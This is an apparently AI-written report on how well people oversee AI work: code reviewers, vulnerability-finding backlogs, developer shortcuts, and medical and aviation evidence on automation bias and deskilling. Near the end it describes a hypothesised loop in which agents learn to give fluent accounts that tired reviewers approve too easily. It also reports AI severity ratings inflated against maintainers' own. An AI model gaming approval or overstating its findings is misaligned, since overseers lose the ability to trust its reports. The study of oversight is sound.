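When agents stop for approval less often, more of the checking has to happen after they finish. OpenAI has a model review every pull request in its internal code, and by October 2025 the same system was reviewing more than 100,000 a day for outside users. Unlike CriticGPT, its predecessor in OpenAI's research, the reviewer can search all of a project's code and run it. In human evaluations, these abilities helped it find more serious problems while raising fewer false alarms.

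Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give a formula for when a comment is worth making. The reviewer should make comments for which this value is high:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves a developer 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 15. A comment that is 60% likely to be correct then saves an average of 36 − 10 − 6 = 20 minutes. For a comment that is 20% likely to be correct, the average is 12 − 10 − 12 = −10 minutes, so the reviewer should leave it out. A comment saves time on average only if the chance that it is correct is greater than one in three.

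The result depends heavily on how hard a comment is to check. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) recalled thinking some comments were wrong, then finding after an hour of digging that the reviewer was right. If every check took an hour, even a comment certain to be correct would save no time in this example. But if the problem would otherwise take up ten hours, a comment would be worth making with only a 12% chance of being correct. The formula therefore gives a higher value to comments about serious problems, and comments about trivial ones can have a negative value even when they are correct.

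OpenAI chose precision over recall for its code reviewer, accepting somewhat fewer caught bugs in exchange for comments that people trust. Developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. When OpenAI trains models to write code, it makes the opposite choice and has automated checks catch as many mistakes as possible, since no developer has to read those warnings.

Developers responded to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments by changing the code. This suggests that the comments are not mostly noise, but it doesn't measure their precision. A developer may make a harmless change just to settle a comment, or ignore a correct comment about something minor. Codex often helped make the changes, so in some cases one AI system may have both raised and fixed the problem with little human judgement. Even the experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to evaluate comments found it hard to tell whether a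 comment was right, because the code was not their own.

High precision makes a review without comments harder to interpret. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely by itself. The other 64% included some with no problems and some with problems that the reviewer missed or considered too uncertain to mention. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, because teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety. According to Trębacz's talk, people at OpenAI had already begun to do this, though the number of problems that got past the reviewer did not yet suggest a large effect. The written account also reports that fewer pull requests needed bug fixes after approval, but gives no number.

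The reviewer and the code writer are also the same underlying model given different tasks, which makes shared errors more likely. OpenAI cannot measure this directly, so it compares how often the reviewer's comments lead to a change. They did so 46% of the time on pull requests written by Codex and 53% of the time on those written by people. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both.

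Alternatively, the reviewer may be slightly worse at judging Codex's code, or developers may care less about code they didn't write. In a separate test, the reviewer found a smaller share of known problems in Codex's code than in people's code, and limiting its computation hurt its performance more on Codex's code. That test included only problems people had already confirmed, so it can't reveal problems that both the model and the people who check it miss.

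### More flaws than people can check

An assistant that is good at finding errors can also create more work than people can handle. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its strongest models to find security flaws in widely used software. Much of this software is open source, and its maintainers have to assess each report and write any fix.

Anthropic publishes a ledger of these flaws. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) reports a count of the ledger's entries by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck. The table shows the figures as of November 2, 2026.

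| Status | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Found in total, whether or not anyone had confirmed them | 37,966 |
| Listed in the ledger | 7,349 |
| Listed, but duplicates or withdrawn | 2,073 |
| Listed and waiting for Anthropic to report them | 193 |
| Listed and reported to maintainers, but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Listed and marked fixed | 217 |

The backlog grew quickly. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the total rose by 11,813 between September 8 and November 2, while the number marked fixed rose by 15.

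The count of 217 probably understates the number of repairs. According to a dashboard from Anthropic (2026), maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to them, which still left about 88% without a known fix. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains that the 629 include every flaw for which a project has published a fix, whether or not its maintainers answered the report. It also notes that VulnCheck sells data on security flaws, which may explain the harsh tone of its criticism.

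A shortage of human time limits the process at several points, starting at Anthropic. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) stated that its models had found over 29,000 possible flaws and that people had reviewed only about 6,000. At an hour each, the remaining 23,000 would take one full-time reviewer more than eleven years. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* adds that Anthropic had confirmed some flaws but not reported them because neither its staff nor its partners had the capacity to handle them.

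Anthropic responded by letting maintainers request scans and sort through the results themselves. It also sent almost 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that had asked for everything. Maintainers get the information sooner this way, but they have to check it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and went through 34 of them. Nineteen were not security flaws, six were low-severity flaws, and VulnCheck lists the other nine as still awaiting assessment.

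These results look very different from Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are valid. That figure covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security firms had checked, and it counts as valid both duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. One project's experience may also not be typical. But a maintainer who receives an unchecked report can't assume that 94.2% of such reports are valid.

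Exaggerated severity ratings give maintainers little help in deciding which reports to read first. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. In October, curl stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws and asked people to post them publicly, because so many reports were arriving from all sources.

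The reports are still valuable. Anthropic says AI-written reports used to be mostly worthless and are now often of high quality, and a maintainer would rather learn of a serious flaw from a report than from an attack. But finding flaws has become much faster than confirming and fixing them. In a survey of more than 80 security leaders cited by Help Net Security, 37% named finding more flaws than they could fix as the biggest barrier to making their software supply safer, and only 11% planned to spend more on detection next.

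Checking flaws more carefully before reporting them can help. KIberblick runs its own small service, which has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and it says 80% now have a fix. Before contacting a maintainer, it checks each flaw and prepares evidence the maintainer can follow. This takes more time per flaw, which limits how many the service can report. The projects may also have been easier to work with than those in Anthropic's ledger, so the checking may not explain the whole difference.

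### The shortcuts developers take

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Most used agents every day. The developers rarely watched an agent at work, partly because they had split their projects into small tasks that finished quickly. Splitting the projects made each result easier to test, but it also encouraged developers to wait for the result instead of following the work.

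Most of the checking therefore happened at the end, and corrections added to it. An agent asked to fix one problem might also change other parts of the code, so developers felt they had to review everything again. If a change covers 40 files and goes through four rounds of corrections after the first review, a careful developer reads those files five times, the equivalent of 200 files. Dhanorkar and colleagues found four shortcuts that people use to keep up.

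Some developers reviewed the plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. This may be partly why Claude Code's users reject so many plans and so few commands, since a plan is short enough to read and seems to settle everything that follows. However, the code can be wrong even when the plan is sound.

Others treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer argued that if people could guarantee good tests, nobody would need to look at the code. Good tests are hard to guarantee, and participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment missed many defects that the supplied tests did not cover.

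A third shortcut was to skim the code, the agent's reasons or its summary of the changes for anything that looked odd. Before submitting code, one developer read through the names and inputs of all the functions to check whether each was needed. This can quickly catch an unnecessary function, but it is unlikely to reveal that two necessary ones run in the wrong order.

Developers trusted agents more when they knew less about the code. One relied on the model whenever the code used an unfamiliar library. Another read every line of a feature written in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, thought the lines "looked legit", and released it. A third gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when the answers agreed, although different models often make the same mistakes.

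One developer avoided these shortcuts, reading and approving every line because colleagues might ask in a meeting exactly how the code worked. Others said they checked code for established systems more strictly than code for prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, since nobody can examine everything an agent does.

Interviews like these can show what people do, but not how often they do it or how many errors get through as a result. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as do all three researchers. The developers were also experienced, worked in well-funded organisations and mostly gave agents small tasks. People with less experience or longer tasks may find it even harder to check the agents' work.

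### How much review an agent needs

Organisations can reduce the load on reviewers by choosing agents whose mistakes are easier to pick out. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a Scale AI study, compared 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' medical records. A typical question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence level, and a rule determined which answers to accept and which to send to a clinician.

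The researchers looked for the cheapest rule that would make at least 76% of the final answers correct, then tested it on cases they had held back.

| System | Accuracy without review | Share of cases needing human review to reach 76% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% |

The two systems are almost equally accurate, but for every 1,000 cases, the first would send clinicians 392 and the second 296. A hospital that chose by accuracy alone would miss this difference. Confidence routing depends on whether a system is less confident when it is wrong, which accuracy doesn't measure.

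These figures apply to one kind of task, one type of rule and a modest target that allows almost a quarter of the final answers to be wrong. They also depend on assumptions about how well the human reviewers perform. If clinicians become less careful as the number of cases grows, as Anthropic's testers seemed to do with prompts, the 96 extra cases could also make them less accurate on the other 296.

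## What medicine and aviation show about long use

Most of the experiments described so far lasted minutes or hours, and coding agents have been in wide use for only a few years. Pilots have flown with automatic controls for decades, and doctors have long used software that marks suspicious areas on medical images. In both fields, people can often find out later who was right. In medicine, for example, a laboratory examines the tissue that a doctor removes, and a missed cancer usually causes symptoms eventually. Records from the two fields therefore give some idea of how relying on automated help for months or years affects people.

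### Why automation leaves people the hard cases

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a job can make the human part of it harder. Designers automate the routine work and leave people the parts they could not automate, including taking over when the system fails. Those parts are the hardest, and people who no longer do the routine work lose the practice and situational awareness they need for them. For example, after two years of approving an agent's changes, an engineer might forget that an old routine pays refunds twice, something they would probably have remembered when they wrote payment code by hand.

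Evidence from aviation supports part of this argument. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, cites a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues in which pilots' rarely practised flying skills had declined. The decline was clearest in cognitive skills such as navigating and recalling procedures. Reviewing AI work also depends mostly on cognitive skills.

People may also check an automated system too little because it usually works, which researchers call complacency. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) concluded that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it.

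How much harm automation does depends on what it takes over. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation improved people's routine performance but worsened their performance when the automation failed. The losses were most likely when a system moved from analysing information to choosing what to do. This suggests that an assistant that points out a suspicious line of code is safer than one that approves the whole change.

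### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a rating, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

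| Radiologists' experience | Images rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Images rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that real systems are wrong far less often than the suggestions in this experiment, and that no patient depended on these ratings. The radiologists also never rated images without suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many they would have got right without them.

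In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten readers from breast screening in Britain's National Health Service judged 60 examinations with and without an AI system that marked suspicious areas. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, they also looked at these cases less often and for less time. The AI gave no verdict, but the readers seem to have taken the absence of a mark as reassurance.

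An AI can raise overall cancer detection while making the cancers it misses much less likely to be found. If it marks 90% of cancers, detection of those has to improve by only 3.6 percentage points to make up for a 32-point loss on the other 10%.

Experience protected people better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, a study of brain scans with only nine readers. Inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI had falsely marked something. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the false marks. An expert can inspect a marked spot and dismiss it, which may be easier than rejecting a rating of a whole image.

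Training in how AI works may protect less well than experience with the task. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six cases with a language model's advice. Those who received advice with serious errors in three cases reasoned less accurately than the others. Every participant had taken the training, so the trial can't show whether the course helped.

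### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Experience protects an overseer only if long use of AI doesn't erode it. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer. A common measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

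*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark possible growths. The centres then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

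The doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) before the system was introduced to 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). On days with AI, the rate was 25.3%. Comparing days with and without AI in the same period would show a gain of 2.9 points, even though the doctors had done better before they had the system. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap between AI-assisted examinations and those from before its introduction could be due to chance. Still, an organisation that tests an AI reviewer against its staff's current unaided work may be using a standard that the AI has already lowered.

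The study was not randomised, and other changes could explain the fall:

- The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, because Poland had suspended a screening programme and the centres took more patients from waiting lists. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani suggested that doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each inspection took, which could have helped to test this.
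- The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the fall.
- The two centres with the highest rates at the start also had the largest falls. Unusually high rates tend to drop back without any cause, so part of the change may be chance.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that two other measures did not fall significantly, and that this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The average number of adenomas per examination dropped from 0.54 to 0.43, but the difference could be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas hardly changed. If doctors did miss more adenomas, they probably missed mainly the less dangerous ones.

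Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. They may instead have changed their habits, for example by searching less actively because the system did the searching on other days.

### Does the loss last?

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they used AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The table shows the share of the doctors' 5,013 examinations in which they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

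| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, and neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards. The trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss for the experienced doctors, because the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The phases also came in a fixed order over many months, during which the inexperienced doctors in particular may have improved for other reasons.

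Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The effect may be a lapse of attention that disappears once people know they have to search for themselves. The two studies also counted different growths, and a lapse that mostly affects small ones would be harder to see in the Norwegian figures.

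Other colonoscopy studies are even more reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. An editorial on that study is titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI later did better colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors and relied on existing records.

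Experiments outside medicine show that unaided performance can drop within minutes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave a randomly chosen group a chatbot for a set of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. In the second experiment, with 585 participants, those who had used the chatbot solved 71% of the last three problems, while the others solved 77%. Chatbot users who had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the difference between answer-seekers and hint-seekers may partly reflect who they were. Nobody earned more for a right answer, and the test followed immediately, so the chatbot group's lower score may reflect lower effort more than lost ability.

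People may also misjudge what they can do alone if they go by their results with AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, participants did better with AI than they did later without it.

The closest match to oversight is a four-week study by Rani and colleagues, which Trattner describes. People judged claims with help from an AI system and were more accurate with it. Over the four weeks, their accuracy at the start of each session did not clearly improve, and their accuracy on new items just after using the AI declined. The study had no group without AI, so something else may have caused the decline.

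Trattner argues that such studies need two comparison groups: people who practised without AI and people who did not practise. Both groups and the people who used AI should later judge new claims without it. If the AI users do worse than those who practised without it, they may only have learned less. Only repeated tests of the same people can show that they lost a skill. Learning less and losing skills are both problems for an organisation, because new reviewers may never gain the skills that experienced ones may lose.

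### The Swedish screening trial

The strongest evidence against general pessimism about AI assistance comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI system scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. As *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

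*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the examinations went to a single radiologist. That means about 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200, which is consistent with the reported 44% fall in reading workload. The arrangement resembles confidence routing, except that a person still looks at every image.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The results cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening and before the next one, or within two years. The table also includes detection rates from an earlier analysis.

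| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* described these results as "Fewer missed cancer cases", based on 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. However, the true difference could be anywhere from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, so they could conclude that AI was not meaningfully worse, but not that it was better.

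The gain in cancers found at screening is much clearer. But the rates imply that the AI group had about 75 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. Later screening would presumably have found some of the additional cancers, and others might never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths or the diagnosis of harmless cancers.

Other trials found smaller gains than the 29% higher detection rate in MASAI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a 13.8% higher rate in a Korean study and a 4% higher rate in another trial, where AI replaced one of two radiologists.

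MASAI is consistent with the eye-tracking study, because the radiologists in MASAI may well have overlooked cancers that the AI failed to mark while finding more of those it did mark. The trial did not test them without AI afterwards, so it can't show whether their own skills changed. It does show that halving the human effort on a task need not increase missed errors.

### What makes screening a favourable case

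Radiologists in a screening programme answer the same narrow question thousands of times, namely whether an image shows signs of cancer. The AI is used for that same question, so developers can measure its accuracy before anyone relies on it. An engineer reviewing an AI agent's work faces a different question with almost every change.

Follow-up also reveals mistakes. A cancer that both the AI and the radiologist missed usually appears in the records within a few years, so MASAI could count such cases. If a programme's count of missed cancers rose, it could change its AI system or return to two readers.

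The kind of help also matters. A mark on an image shows the radiologist a place to inspect, which takes seconds. Sánchez contrasts this with a trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 physicians diagnosed complicated written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez hypothesizes that the physicians did not know when to accept GPT-4's diagnoses, because checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The trial did not test this explanation.

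### Does overseeing agents degrade the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, an August 2026 position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. Its central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who supervise an agent do less of the underlying work, so they lose the skills and awareness they need to judge the agent. They also have to follow long streams of actions, which leads to approval fatigue.

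The paper adds that training on approval can turn this into a feedback loop, because tired people approve fluent, simple accounts too easily, and agents then learn to produce accounts that are even easier to approve.

The medical studies best support the claim about attention. Readers looked less at cancers that the AI had not marked, and the Polish doctors' results are consistent with a habit of searching less. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is much weaker, because the Norwegian trial found no such loss and the Polish results have other explanations. None of these studies tests the feedback loop.

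MASAI is evidence against the broadest version of the claim, that more automation always worsens oversight. Practice can also improve overseers. It did so in the fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues, although the practised raters became less accurate when they saw verdicts.

People who oversee AI agents may be at greater risk of losing their skills than the evidence from medicine suggests. A doctor who uses AI in a colonoscopy still steers the camera and examines the bowel, and so keeps practising. A programmer whose agent writes all the code gets little practice at writing it, and so is more like a pilot who rarely flies by hand.

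Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. This is a fair reason for caution, but it is an argument by analogy, and the paper presents no new data.

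It proposes many remedies, such as having people record their own view before they see the agent's, enforcing breaks, and barring people from giving approvals that benefit them. It also suggests moving people between tasks with and without AI. The Polish centres did something similar by alternating days, and detection seemed to fall on the days without AI. Alternating may therefore preserve a skill without preserving the effort to use it. Regular unaided work would be a better safeguard if someone also measured how well people did it.

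### When nobody learns of the error

Oversight of AI work often lacks the follow-up that makes it possible to measure how well screening works. Customers may eventually report a double refund, but nobody may ever discover that an AI agent's safety research reached the wrong conclusion. An organisation's reviewers could then catch fewer errors every month, and the falling count in its records would look like progress.

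Even when the outcomes are available, individual overseers may not see the pattern. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used the model before anyone evaluated it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had seen the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not judge the overall error rate.

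Organisations can create some of the missing follow-up by planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many the overseer catches, which Mitchell and colleagues also recommend. If a reviewer's true detection rate fell from 70% to 50%, an organisation would need about 90 planted errors before the change and 90 after it to have an 80% chance of recognising the fall. With one planted error in every 50 items, the reviewer would have to check 4,500 items in each period. Planting errors more often gives an answer sooner but adds to the review volume. Pooling results across a team also helps, but may hide one person's decline.

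Having people review the same kind of work without AI would show whether they still have the skill. A comparison group that keeps working without AI, which the Polish study lacked, would show whether a decline has some other cause, such as a heavier workload.

Planted errors can show that people have stopped looking, but they cover only mistakes that somebody has thought of. A reviewer who catches every planted arithmetic error may still miss the double refund, because the person who chose the errors didn't know about the old routine either.
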